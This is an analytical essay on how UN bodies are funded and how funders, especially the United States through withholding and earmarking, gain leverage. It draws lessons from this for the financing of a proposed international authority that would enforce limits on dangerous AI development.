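# Funding as a source of influence over international authorities, and what it means for a world AI enforcer

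## How international bodies are funded and how funding gives influence

States set up international organisations by agreement to do work that no state can do well alone, such as keeping a ceasefire, tracking an epidemic or inspecting nuclear plants. These organisations have staff, offices and legal mandates, but almost none of them can tax anyone. Most of their income comes from governments, and a smaller part comes from foundations, companies and other international bodies. Funders can refuse money, delay it or tie it to a purpose, which sometimes gives them financial leverage, the ability to change what the body does. A body is independent to the extent that it can carry out its mandate against the wishes of any single funder.

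A world AI enforcer is a proposed international authority with the power to verify and enforce limits on dangerous AI development everywhere. Its funding would matter because it would have to act against some of the states best able to pay for it. No such authority exists, so the evidence has to come from existing bodies, above all the United Nations system (the UN and its agencies, funds and programmes).

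### Who decides on each dollar

United Nations (2024) statistics divide the UN system's revenue into four types. Assessed contributions, or dues, are payments that member states must make, in amounts set by an agreed formula. Core voluntary contributions are optional, and the receiving body's governing organs decide how to spend them. Earmarked contributions are also optional, but the donor ties them to a theme, country or project. Own income is revenue that the body collects itself through fees, levies or investments.

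A trust fund holds money, usually earmarked, apart from the main budget and under rules agreed with the donors. In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money in one trust fund and allocate it jointly.

Most of the United Nations system's income is earmarked. *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (Tamonan, 2026) puts the system's total income for 2024 at $68.3 billion, of which $41.4 billion was earmarked, $13.8 billion was dues and $5.3 billion was core voluntary money. An agency with a budget of $100 million, split in roughly those proportions, would have about $61 million in earmarked money, $20 million in dues and $8 million in core voluntary money.

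| Income | Amount | Who decides whether it arrives | Who decides what it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | $20 million | Nobody, in law: members owe it | All members, voting on the budget |
| Core voluntary | $10 million | Each donor | All members, voting on the budget |
| Earmarked by one donor | $40 million | Each donor | That donor, if the agency accepts the terms |
| Earmarked, in a pooled fund | $20 million | Each donor | The fund's donors jointly, under its rules |
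| Own income | $10 million | The agency's customers | All members, voting on the budget |

Suppose the agency has 193 members with one vote each, and its richest member owes 22% of the dues. That member pays $4.4 million and gets one of the 193 votes on how to spend the $40 million that the members control together. If it then gives another $12 million for a laboratory of its choice, it alone decides how that money is spent. A member that owes 0.001% of the dues pays $200 and has the same vote over the $40 million, but no say over the other $60 million.

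Even the $40 million shared budget goes partly to support projects that the members as a whole never chose. This is because agencies often spend core money on courting donors (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2024, *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*), and the UN has complained that earmarked programmes do not cover their full costs.

### The scale of assessments

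Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, members pay the organisation's expenses in shares set by the General Assembly, where all 193 members have a vote. The Assembly lists each member's percentage in a table called the scale of assessments, which it revises every three years. The current scale covers 2025 to 2027.

The United Nations' *Regular budget and working capital fund* lists the elements of the calculation, which starts from gross national income, the total income of a country's residents and firms. Officials convert it to dollars, normally at market exchange rates, and average it over three years and over six, so that one boom or slump does not change a country's bill sharply. They lower the figure for developing countries with foreign debt. They then give any country whose income per head is below the average for all members a reduction equal to 80% of its percentage shortfall. A country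 at half the average has a shortfall of 50%, so 40% is taken off the income used to set its bill. Members above the average make up the difference.

Three limits apply at the end of the calculation. No member pays less than 0.001% of the budget or more than 22%, and no country on the UN's list of least developed countries pays more than 0.01%.

*United Nations Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) puts the UN's regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion, of which the United States owes 22%, China 20% and Japan 6.9%. The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's share rose by 4.75 points at the last revision, passing 20% for the first time, while Japan's fell by about one point. The permanent members of the Security Council pay larger shares of the separate peacekeeping budget, with the United States paying about 26% and China about 24%. The least any member owes toward the regular budget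 in 2026 is $34,504.

That last figure comes from Brett Schaefer's congressional testimony, *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (2026). Schaefer, of the American Enterprise Institute, wants the United States to make more use of its financial leverage, and objects that countries paying the minimum have the same vote in the General Assembly as it does. But the United States also benefits from the formula, since it is the only member whose share the 22% ceiling reduces.

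A scale based on national income gives a few members most of the power to harm the UN by not paying. The United States and China together owe 42% of the regular budget, and no other member owes as much as 7%. Only those two could each cause a general crisis on their own by not paying. The ceiling on any one member's share seems to favour the richest member, but it also limits how much the UN can lose when that member does not pay.

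### Principals and agents

Political scientists usually explain the link between money and control with the principal-agent model from economics. A principal gives a task to an agent. The agent knows more about the work and may have its own aims, so the principal uses contracts, monitoring and pay to control it. Here, the member states are the principals and the international body is the agent. States delegate to it because it has global reach, expertise and a credibility that a single government would lack.

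The type of funding changes how many principals an agency has. Under core funding, as Reinsberg and Siauwijaya describe it, donors pool their money and have to exercise control together as a "collective principal", which dilutes the influence of each. Under earmarked funding, each donor makes its own contract with the agency, setting the purpose of the money, how the work is done and what reports the donor gets. The World Health Organization wrote 3,000 such reports to individual donors in 2016. Agencies know that a dissatisfied donor can take its money elsewhere, so they compete with each other.

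Scholars disagree about whether this control does any good. Some hold that donors need it because an agency with guaranteed income can stray from its purpose or waste money. Others hold that donors use it for their own ends and that bodies with more autonomy do their jobs better. The model cannot show which view is right, because either could explain the same contract. A government that pays only for vaccine deliveries and demands a report on each one may have good reason to distrust the agency's managers, or it may want orders for a manufacturer at home. The model does predict that a single donor's control grows as money moves from the shared budget into separate contracts.

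### Four ways of using money

Withholding means refusing or delaying dues in order to change what a body does. Arrears are dues owed and unpaid for any reason. On 30 September 2026 the United States owed $1.31 billion to the UN's regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. The Congressional Research Service attributes these sums to a mismatch between the American and UN fiscal years, a 1994 law that caps the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25%, late payments, and deliberate withholding. Only deliberate withholding is clearly an attempt at leverage, although the cap has a political purpose too. Withholding breaks a legal obligation, and under Article 19 of the Charter, members that fall too far behind lose their General Assembly vote unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond their control. Because the budget is shared, a shortfall can also harm programmes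 the payer supports along with those it wants to stop.

Earmarking is more precise and breaks no rule. A donor may earmark money without wanting to control the organisation. It may think one project is more effective than the others, or easier to defend to the legislature that approves the money. Together, these choices give donors influence, because the body ends up doing the work they happened to pick. When a grant runs out, the donor can decline to renew it and does not have to explain why.

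Donors can also seek narrower influence by paying for particular staff or tasks. The law professor Kristina Daugirdas reports in *Funding Global Governance* that some governments have offered the World Health Organization money on condition that it hire their nationals to run the project, and that others have tried to bar it from spending their gifts in countries they have sanctioned. The organisation's legal office screens agreements for such terms. Control over posts can matter more than control over projects, because donors who can end most of an office's jobs have little need to attach conditions. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, founded in 2017, grew within three years to more than 150 staff in New York, but the regular budget paid for only eight of the posts and the rest depended on donors.

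The last method is to leave, which ends a member's obligation to pay but also gives up its vote. In January 2026 President Trump told American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities, and the United States left the World Health Organization the same month. Schaefer defends these decisions but criticises how the administration made them. It announced most of them without giving reasons, and it left many other organisations uncertain for more than a year about whether American money would come. Schaefer thinks this weakened American influence. The criticism is notable because Schaefer advocates using leverage, and a threat to leave can change a body's conduct only if the body knows what would make the member stay.

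### How earmarks entered the UN

Earmarked money became the UN's main income through a series of small rule changes. The political scientist Erin Graham, in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (2024), dates the start of these changes well before the 1990s, where most accounts begin. In its early decades the UN expanded technical assistance, which sent experts and training to poorer countries. It used voluntary contributions to fund two programmes for this, the Expanded Program on Technical Assistance and the Special Fund. Voluntary funding freed members from any duty to pay for them and gave donors more influence. But the rules of both programmes forbade earmarks, so donors could choose how much to give, but not what the money was for.

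The UN changed its rules in the 1960s to lift that ban, so that it could accept extra money the Netherlands and Sweden were offering for specific purposes. The UN Development Programme, which had taken over the work of both earlier programmes, lifted its prohibition in 1967. According to Graham, the donors meant their earmarked gifts to add to unrestricted ones so that the UN could do more, not to move decisions from the governing bodies to individual donors. Some forty years later, other governments were using the same rules to limit the UN to work they approved of, by giving earmarked money in place of unrestricted money. By 2021, donors earmarked 61% of the UN system's $60 billion budget and nearly 80% of contributions to its development work.

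Graham's earlier article, *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations* (2017), explains why the UN's supporters, rather than its critics, began offering donors more control. A government that wants an organisation to grow has to attract money from less enthusiastic governments, and it can do so by offering them more control. Governments that prefer a small organisation have no reason to make giving easier.

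The UN's financial regulations of 1950 already provided for money "accepted for purposes specified by the donor", so the ban on earmarks in the assistance programmes may have been an exception to a looser general rule. Few governments intended the change in the 1960s, but some have since deliberately chosen earmarks as a substitute for the voting power they lacked. *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, a study of climate funds by Graham and Alexandria Serdaru, found this pattern in the rules that wealthy states sought. At funds attached to development banks, votes depend on money, which gave the wealthy states control. At funds inside the UN system, where the norm of equal votes is strong, they pressed for rules that allowed earmarks.

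The change has proved hard to reverse. In 2018 UN members adopted a Funding Compact, in which donors promised to give a larger share of their voluntary funding as core funding, and the agencies promised more transparency and efficiency in return. That share has since fallen.

### The work that earmarks endanger most

A donor that pays for a well in one district rather than another distorts an organisation's priorities, but the well still provides water. Daugirdas argues that the danger is greater when an organisation sets standards or judges its members' conduct, because the value of that work depends on impartiality.

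A donor may pay an international body to write standards that suit the donor's own industries. If other states suspect this, even without proof, they have less reason to follow the standards. Officials who judge governments may also hold back criticism of one whose money they need, which is hard for outsiders to detect because the criticism is never published.

One case became public in 2016, after the UN listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among the parties to armed conflict that commit grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for counter-terrorism and humanitarian programmes unless the UN took the coalition off the list, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed it. Ban then told the press that millions of other children would have suffered if countries had stopped funding UN programmes, as "was suggested to me". Heads of organisations rarely name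 money as the reason for a decision, and Ban was in his last months in the job. Money may not have been the whole reason, though. *Foreign Policy* reported at the time that Saudi Arabia had also threatened to break off relations with the UN.

The threat was aimed at relief work, not at the office that drew up the list. A secure budget for that office would not have helped, because the official above it also had to raise money for refugees. A world AI enforcer would mostly set limits and judge whether members keep them. It would be open to the same pressure if it sat inside a larger organisation with other programmes to fund.

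International bodies that depend on donors can still criticise governments. Voluntary contributions supplied 63% of the UN human rights office's $179 million budget in 2019, yet its head, the High Commissioner, criticises member states fairly often. The UN's Office of Counter-Terrorism is less critical, and the number of donors may be part of the reason. Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80% of its budget, and commentators have blamed this for its limited interest in abuses that governments commit in the name of fighting terrorism. That inference is plausible but weak, since an office set up to help governments fight terrorism might avoid the topic whoever paid for it.

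Most reform proposals ask states to pay more dues and earmark less. Daugirdas doubts that states will, and proposes formal rules on which conditions an organisation may accept from them. At present that mostly depends on the informal habits of individual offices. These habits are fragile because an official who refuses a gift loses the work it would have paid for and annoys a government. Many of the people who would have to refuse are on short contracts. UN inspectors found in 2014 that about 45% of the UN system's personnel did not hold regular staff posts. Daugirdas thinks outsiders know too little about current practice to draft the rules yet, and asks for disclosure first.

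### What the United States and China could threaten in 2024

The two largest payers of UN dues differ widely in how much of their funding is voluntary. By Schaefer's figures, the United States paid the UN system $3.2 billion in assessed contributions and $11 billion in voluntary ones in 2024, so about 77% of its total was voluntary. China paid $2.2 billion in assessed contributions and $265 million in voluntary ones, which made its voluntary share about 11%.

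The United States could make many separate threats because it could end any part of the $11 billion without breaking an obligation, cutting one agency or project while still funding the others. For some agencies, the threat was close to one of closure, because the United States gave more than half of all government contributions to the World Food Programme, the UN refugee agency and the International Organization for Migration. It could also withhold dues, as it had done before. Such threats are weaker when the funder values the work, because it loses something by carrying them out. The American money went largely to feeding and sheltering people, which American governments had their own reasons for wanting.

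China made few voluntary contributions that it could withdraw, so it could not use them to punish one programme and spare another. Almost all its leverage came from the shared budgets, where it could refuse its dues or pay them late. Members' regular dues for 2026 were due on 8 February, and United Nations (2026) records show that China paid its $641 million on 1 September, more than three months after Japan. The year before, it paid on 29 October, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). Paying so late does little to help an organisation that is short of cash, but the payer still meets its obligation in full by the end of the year and keeps its vote. We cannot tell from the dates whether China delayed on purpose. It made no public demand when it paid late, and slow budgeting in Beijing would also explain the dates.

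The 2024 pattern of American funding no longer holds. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has delayed or halted payments to the regular budget, to peacekeeping and to many agencies, and Schaefer expects the official figures for 2025 to show a sharp fall. Where the United States has already stopped paying, it can no longer threaten to cut funding, so its leverage is the offer to resume payments.

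## What the United States has obtained by withholding UN dues

Since the 1980s the United States has repeatedly withheld UN dues and offered to pay once the UN made certain changes. Congress usually wrote the terms, and the UN usually made at least part of the change. This does not prove that withholding caused the change, because other large payers often wanted the same reform, and in some cases officials had started on it before Congress acted. The effect of withholding is the difference between what the UN did and what it would probably have done if the United States had paid on time.

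### A say over the budget

In 1985 the United States' dues were 25% of the UN's regular budget, and it had one of 159 votes on how to spend the money. The General Assembly needed a two-thirds majority to pass a budget, and developing countries could form that majority without any large contributor.

That August Congress passed an amendment, sponsored by Senator Nancy Kassebaum, that barred the United States from paying more than 20% of the UN's regular budget unless the UN gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to their payments. This meant holding back about $40 million a year from a budget of some $830 million. The actual shortfall was larger, because the Reagan administration had begun to pay its dues late in the year and a deficit-reduction law was cutting federal spending generally.

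In December 1986 the General Assembly adopted resolution 41/213, a weaker concession than weighted voting, which would have required amending the UN Charter. Under the resolution, a committee of member states would review the size and priorities of each budget early and make recommendations by consensus, so a large contributor on the committee could hold out for changes before the Assembly voted. The Assembly could still pass a budget by the two-thirds majority set in the Charter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Funding to the United Nations System* (2018) notes that members have adopted nearly all budget decisions by consensus since the late 1980s. This practice gives the United States a strong bargaining position but no veto. The Assembly passed the budget over an American vote against it in December 2007 and December 2020.

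Japan had proposed the expert group whose report led to the resolution, and the Soviet Union had complained for years about the growth of the budget. Like every other large payer, both stood to gain from consensus. The developing countries did not, because it meant giving up the free use of their majority, but they agreed to it in a year when the UN was running out of cash. American withholding is probably the best explanation for their consent. It explains less about the form of the new process, which came largely from the experts.

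The United States was slow to keep its side of the bargain. Congress kept attaching conditions, and President Reagan waited until September 1988 to release withheld dues and order a plan for paying the arrears.

### Inspectors at the UN and the World Bank

In October 1993 Congress ordered the State Department to withhold 10% of the year's regular dues, roughly $30 million, until the UN had an independent office with powers like those of an American inspector general, who audits and investigates a government department from within. The General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services on 29 July 1994.

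The UN would probably have had some kind of internal inspector even without the threat from Congress. Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general who had run the UN's administration, called for an inspector general in a report of March 1993. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali set up an inspection office that September, a month before Congress passed its law. The threat may have secured more protection for the larger office that replaced this one, since the General Assembly must approve both the appointment and the removal of the new office's head.

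The office's own funding later became a weakness. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in 2006 that the UN's auditors relied on the programmes they audited to pay for much of their work, and that managers could refuse to pay. Managers could therefore put pressure on the auditors by withholding money, as Congress had done to the UN on a larger scale.

Congress had a larger sum to withhold at the World Bank. The Bank's International Development Association lends on easy terms to poor countries and needs new contributions from donor governments every three years. In 1993 the American contribution under discussion was more than $3 billion. Barney Frank, who chaired the House subcommittee that had to authorise it, made clear to the Bank that the money depended on an independent complaints panel. The Bank's directors created the Inspection Panel that September.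 Its three members investigate complaints from people who believe a Bank project has harmed them because staff broke the Bank's rules.

Congress was one of several sources of pressure on the Bank. In 1992 an independent review had found that the Bank broke its own resettlement rules when it supported the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river. Campaigners in India and Washington had turned that finding into a scandal, and some of the Bank's own directors had proposed an inspection unit. But Congress controlled contributions that the Bank needed by a certain date. Because these were voluntary, Congress broke no obligation by threatening to withhold them.

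Defenders of financial leverage argue that international officials answer to nobody unless a funder insists on it. The World Bank's Inspection Panel supports this argument better than the UN's oversight office does. Villagers displaced by a dam had neither money nor votes at the Bank, and Congress got them a hearing by threatening to withhold funds. It could have used the same threat to win a contract for an American engineering firm, so the case shows that leverage can produce accountability when the funder chooses to demand it.

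### The 25% cap on peacekeeping

The UN charges its members for peacekeeping under a separate scale, and in the mid-1990s the American share was about 31%. An April 1994 law barred the government from paying more than 25% from October 1995. Congress wanted the UN to lower the American rate to 25%. Until it did, the United States would leave the difference unpaid, about 6% of the UN's peacekeeping costs.

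| Year | Rate the UN charged | Most that US law allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 31.0% | 25% |
| 2001 | 28.1% | 25%, later raised to 28.15% |
| 2009 | 26.0% | 27.1% |
| 2016 | 28.6% | 27.14% |
| 2018 | 28.4% | 25% |
| 2026 | 26.1% | 25% |

US law caps the country's share of UN peacekeeping costs at 25%, but the UN has never charged it that little. From 2001 to 2016 Congress kept raising the cap to near the UN's rate, and in some years above it, so the law put little or no pressure on anyone. Congress stopped raising the cap in 2017. The State Department estimated that new arrears, mainly from the cap and a related change in how the United States used credits from past missions, would come to $274.6 million for that fiscal year and $251.6 million for the next.

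The American rate has fallen by about two points since then. *Written Testimony of Peter Yeo* (Yeo 2026) credits American negotiators for this rather than the cap. Yeo heads the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American support of the UN.

China's growing share of the regular budget appears to be a third cause of the lower American rate. Each permanent member of the Security Council pays its regular-budget share plus a surcharge, which covers the discounts that poorer countries receive. The surcharge is the same percentage for all five members. It added 29% to the American share in 2018 but only 19% by 2026. Over the same years, China's share of the regular budget rose from about 8% to 20%, so China now pays for far more of the discounts. That would have lowered the American rate even if the United States had paid every bill in full.

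At present rates the cap leaves only about $60 million a year unpaid, so most of the recent growth in the American peacekeeping debt has other causes.

### The Helms-Biden bargain

By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN so much that it was close to losing its vote in the General Assembly. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a fierce critic of the UN, agreed with Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, and the Clinton administration on terms for paying the debt. Congress passed the terms in November 1999.

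The United States would pay $819 million of its arrears in stages. It would also forgive $107 million the UN owed it if the UN reduced the American peacekeeping debt by the same amount. In return, the Assembly had to lower the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22% and the peacekeeping share from about 30% to 25%, and the UN had to meet other benchmarks.

In December 2000, after more than a year of lobbying by the American ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, the Assembly cut the regular share to 22% and the peacekeeping share to about 28%. The United States got the full cut it had demanded in the regular share, but less than half the cut it had demanded in the peacekeeping share. Congress accepted the result and in October 2001 raised its own cap to 28.15%.

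The normal working of the scale cannot explain the 22%. The United States earned more than a quarter of the world's income at the time, so a scale based on income alone would have raised its share. Other members had to pay more to make up for the richest member's reduction. American diplomats had a precedent, because the Assembly had lowered the ceiling to 25% at Washington's request in the early 1970s. Ted Turner, the American media owner, also helped by giving about $34 million to cover the gap in the first year, when other governments had already fixed their budgets for 2001. The precedent and Turner's gift made the deal easier, but it is hard to see why the Assembly would have agreed to it without the arrears.

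The three percentage points that the United States gained are worth about $104 million on the 2026 regular budget alone. In exchange, it paid money that the UN said it already owed.

Schaefer calls Helms-Biden the most prominent success of this tactic and wants Congress to repeat it. The bargain was easier for the UN to accept because the main demands were numbers that anyone could check and the law stated what the United States would pay in return. The president and both parties in Congress had also agreed to the terms, so other governments had some reason to expect the money.

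Even so, the House of Representatives held up the largest instalment, $582 million, until after the attacks of 11 September 2001, about nine months after the Assembly had voted. In May 2001, while the payment was still held up, other members voted the United States off the UN Commission on Human Rights for the first time since the commission was founded in 1947. Some diplomats blamed resentment over the unpaid dues, although the United States had also just angered its allies over climate policy and missile defence.

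### UNESCO and the automatic penalty

In 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization applied to join the World Health Organization as a state. Secretary of State James Baker threatened to end American funding for any international body that raised the PLO's status, and the health organisation's members voted to postpone the application. Congress then wrote the threat into law in acts of 1990 and 1994, which the president cannot waive. They bar American funding for any UN body that admits the PLO as a member, or that gives full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood.

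In October 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States immediately stopped paying its 22% of the agency's dues, about $80 million a year. UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes, but Palestine remained a member. The United States lost its vote there in 2013 and left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, after Congress gave the executive branch temporary authority to pay. In July 2025 it announced it would leave again.

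UNESCO's members voted to admit Palestine even though they knew the American penalty was automatic and could not be a bluff. The loss of funding mainly hurt the agency's staff and the people who used its programmes, while the governments in the majority gained a symbolic victory that many of them had wanted for decades. American diplomats could not offer partial payment in return for a partial concession, and once Palestine had joined, the only way to satisfy the law was to expel it.

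The law may still have influenced other agencies. In the decade after 2011, the only other UN specialised agency to admit Palestine was the UN Industrial Development Organization, in 2018. The United States had left that body in the 1990s, so it had no American dues to lose. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had warned publicly in 2011 that agencies could lose funding if Palestine made further applications.

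The law probably discouraged some Palestinian applications, which would fit this pattern. But the Palestinian leadership decided where to apply, and it had its own reasons to hold back, since it received American aid and was trying to keep American support for talks with Israel. Most agencies never had to choose between a Palestinian application and American money. It is much less certain that the law would have changed an agency's vote, since it failed to do so in the one clear test.

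Congress has also tried to punish individual programmes within the UN's regular budget. Since the 1980s the United States has withheld its share of the cost of certain activities related to the Palestinians. The Congressional Research Service considers such withholding largely symbolic, because the UN can usually cover the gap with surpluses elsewhere in the budget. A cut to an agency that depends mainly on its members' contributions does real damage, as it did at UNESCO. But that damage did not give the United States leverage, because the states that could have reversed the decision Washington opposed were not the ones suffering from the cut.

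### The stop in payments in 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organisations, and the administration held back most payments during the review. According to Yeo, the United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget that year. The administration also took back some $2 billion that Congress had approved for the accounts that fund UN dues and voluntary contributions, using two packages of cuts, only the first of which Congress passed. The administration still gave where it chose to. In December it pledged $2 billion to pooled funds run by the UN's humanitarian office, and it has since paid.

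The American debt to the UN regular budget rose from $995 million in September 2024 to $1.5 billion a year later (United Nations, 2025), about 80% of what all members then owed. The debt reached $2.19 billion by February 2026.

American officials wanted a smaller and cheaper UN, but at first the administration did not publish its conditions for paying, whereas Congress had done so in 1999. A list became public only in April 2026. Reuters' *US conditions for paying U.N. dues include China curbs* (2026), relaying a story by the news service Devex, described two diplomatic notes that set out nine "quick-hit" reforms. It named five: an overhaul of the UN pension system, an end to long-distance business-class travel for many staff, further cuts to senior posts, a 10% reduction in "long-standing, ineffective peacekeeping missions", and a block on Chinese payments into a discretionary fund in the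 secretary-general's office.

In return, the administration reportedly promised to pay a "significant" part of its debt during 2026. The UN could not know from this how much it would receive, or whether making eight of the nine reforms would be enough.

### How large the cuts were

The biggest change, a cut in the UN's budget and staff, had come before the list. Secretary-General António Guterres first planned to keep the 2026 budget at about the 2025 level of $3.7 billion. In September 2025 he instead proposed a budget of $3.238 billion and cutting 2,681 jobs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief proposes 15 pct budget cut in 2026*. On 30 December the Assembly adopted a budget of $3.45 billion and agreed to abolish about 2,900 posts.

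American accounts often describe this as a 15% cut. In *Statement of Ambassador Michael Waltz* (2026), the American ambassador to the UN told senators that "we cut the regular budget by about 15 percent", or $570 million, and that American dues had fallen by about $126 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) also gives 15%.

The UN's budget resolutions show a smaller cut. The Assembly approved $3.72 billion for 2025 and $3.45 billion for 2026, a fall of about $270 million, or 7%. Schaefer and Yeo, who disagree about most of this subject, both use the $270 million figure. The 15% figure is the cut Guterres proposed in September, but the Assembly adopted a larger budget than he had asked for. With its share at 22%, the United States saves about $59 million a year from the approved cut, less than half of what Waltz told the Senate.

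By September 2026 the UN was completing the departure of just over 1,000 staff, so many of the 2,900 posts being cut were probably vacant or would disappear without a dismissal. The reduction in the regular budget was still the largest in the UN's history.

American non-payment was probably the main cause of these cuts. Guterres had intended to hold spending level and changed course as cash ran short. The UN had struggled with late payments since at least 2019, and other members contributed to the shortage in 2025. Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025) reported that the UN had collected 66% of the year's dues by the end of September, compared with 78% at the same point in 2024, and that China, Russia and Mexico all still owed money. But each of them owed far less than the United States.

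A shortage of cash forces the UN to make cuts whatever the United States wants, so American leverage is better judged by which cuts it made. Some closely followed American requests. The Assembly ordered a review of staff pay and began a process to change the pension fund. At American urging, it also told the Office of Internal Oversight Services, which Congress had pressed for three decades earlier, to prioritise cases that could lead to disciplinary action or recover large sums.

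Other cuts look more like the result of a cash shortage. In December 2025, more than 40 countries complained that the cuts fell too heavily on the UN's human rights work.

In October 2025 the UN ordered a 25% cut in peacekeeping personnel, which withdrew more than 13,000 soldiers and police from conflict zones. Schaefer lists the cut among the results that the United States successfully pressed for, while Yeo lists it as damage to American interests. Yeo points to the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the Trump administration had brokered a peace agreement with Rwanda and was relying on UN troops to help monitor a ceasefire. The mission there shrank from nearly 10,500 soldiers at the start of 2025 to just over 8,100. Guterres has since reported that full monitoring would take another 1,500 to 2,500 soldiers.

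Both accounts can be right, because the administration wanted cheaper peacekeeping and also wanted this mission to succeed. It had no good way to seek lower costs by withholding money from peacekeeping in general without harming the mission.

The same contradiction appeared in the Security Council in September 2025, when the United States won approval for a force to fight gangs in Haiti, with logistical support that members would fund through their peacekeeping dues. During the debate, China accused the United States of failing to honour its funding commitments and gave this as a reason to doubt that the force could work.

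### What the United States paid in 2026

Guterres warned in January 2026 that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse". In February the United States paid about $160 million towards its regular-budget arrears, which was less than 5% of its total debt. It had also paid $684 million for peacekeeping after the Security Council renewed several missions and approved the Haiti force. Schaefer approves of these payments as rewards because he thinks pressure alone does not win cooperation.

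On 4 August the State Department notified Congress that it planned to pay $725 million towards the regular budget and $125 million for operations in Haiti and Congo. Some Republicans objected that the UN had not done enough to deserve it (Associated Press, *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations*, 2026). The department told reporters that it would release the money only if the UN continued to reform and cut spending (Dunyo, *U.S. Plans to Pay 725 Million Dollars Toward Debt Owed to UN*, 2026).

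The $725 million arrived on 15 September, four days after a $102 million payment for peacekeeping. InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency, quoted a UN spokesman as saying that the United States was no longer in danger of losing its General Assembly vote in 2027.

The administration may have meant the payment as a reward for reform, but the April conditions only partly support that reading. Pension reform had started but was not finished. Dunyo's *UN Warns of Possible Funding Shortfall in September* reported that the UN's controller announced a new peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion in July and called it a 9.7% cut. That is close to the 10% in the American notes, but the budget is only about 5% below the $5.39 billion that Schaefer gives for the previous year. In the notes, the United States also requested cuts to missions that had failed, not to peacekeeping as a whole.

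The risk that the United States would lose its General Assembly vote explains the payment at least as well as the UN's reforms do. The payment was large enough to remove that risk, and it came a week before world leaders gathered in New York for the Assembly's annual debate. If that risk was the main reason, the penalty for non-payment influenced the United States more than the reforms did.

No further large payment or new list of American demands appears to have become public between October and early December 2026. The dispute continues, and on 18 November a Russian deputy foreign minister complained to the state outlet Sputnik that the American debt was affecting the UN's work (*US Debt to UN Affects Organization's Activity*, 2026).

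American officials have had trouble measuring what the pressure has achieved. In January 2026 the State Department's inspector general found that the bureau responsible for the UN had "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" for management reform. Congress required written agreements that would let American auditors see the financial records of every international organisation that receives American money. In June the department reported that it had not reached one with any UN body.

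### Whether paying would have achieved more

Schaefer told Congress in April 2026 that withholding money had historically been the most effective way to force savings and better oversight on a reluctant UN. Schaefer wants the United States to use its current debt to get the UN to limit the American share of peacekeeping costs to 25%, lower UN salaries and close UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees. Under this proposal, the United States would make each payment when the UN completed a particular reform.

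The 22% ceiling and the consensus budget are good evidence for this view. Some of Schaefer's recent examples are weaker, such as the Security Council's decisions to end the UN force in Lebanon and to endorse an American-led board to oversee the ceasefire in Gaza. Schaefer quotes the analyst Richard Gowan on the Council's deference, but Gowan attributes it to the American veto and to fear that Trump will punish other countries or abandon the UN. The United States would have had these advantages even if it had paid its dues.

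Yeo replies that the United States gets reforms when it pays its dues. Between 2010 and 2015, when the United States was mostly up to date with its peacekeeping dues, the UN reorganised how it supports its field missions and cut the cost per peacekeeper by 18%. In 2016 the Security Council gave the secretary-general power to send home whole units whose members had committed widespread sexual abuse. These cases show that the UN can reform without a financial threat.

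Yeo's larger claim, that peacekeeping costs fell by 35% over the following decade, is weaker evidence. The UN closed several big missions in those years, including one in Mali that the country's government had told to leave. American arrears from the 25% cap also grew from 2017, so the United States was not in good standing for most of the decade.

Opponents of withholding also object that states have a treaty obligation to pay their dues and should not have to be persuaded. A UN spokesman said this when the nine conditions became public, but American governments have not fully accepted it. In 1965 the Soviet Union and France were refusing to pay for peacekeeping operations they opposed, and the other members decided not to take away their votes. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador, then announced that the United States reserved the same right to make exceptions. Some members of Congress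 still deny that the unpaid sums are debts at all. Goldberg's position is dangerous for the UN because any other large payer can adopt it and make demands that Washington would dislike.

Finally, Yeo argues that rivals gain when the United States stops paying or leaves, but some of the evidence is weak. Yeo notes that China-backed candidates won the leadership of four specialised agencies between 2017 and 2021, while the Trump administration was cutting funds and withdrawing from UN bodies. But three of those four leaders had first won their posts between 2013 and 2015, under President Obama. Yeo also cites the 2022 election of an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to head the International Telecommunication Union, after the Biden administration had repaired relations. She won by 139 votes to 25, but her opponent was Russian, and Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier.

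After the United States stopped paying UNESCO and then left, China became the agency's largest funder, providing more than 15% of its assessed budget. China pressed UNESCO to support job training in countries that had joined its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. China's dues would have grown with its economy anyway, but if the United States had remained a paying member, it could have argued against the training programmes and voted on them.

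## Why unpaid dues can stop the UN

The United States brought the UN close to insolvency within about a year of stopping its payments. The UN has small reserves and almost no way to borrow. Until June 2026, its rules also meant that unpaid dues in one year reduced every member's later bills.

### Reserves for less than a month

A national government that runs short of tax revenue can borrow to pay its staff. As the journalist Adla Massoud explains in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*, the UN may not borrow from banks, so when dues don't arrive it can only draw on reserves and slow its spending. Since the mid-1980s, American spending laws have also forbidden the use of US dues to pay interest on an international organisation's outside loans.

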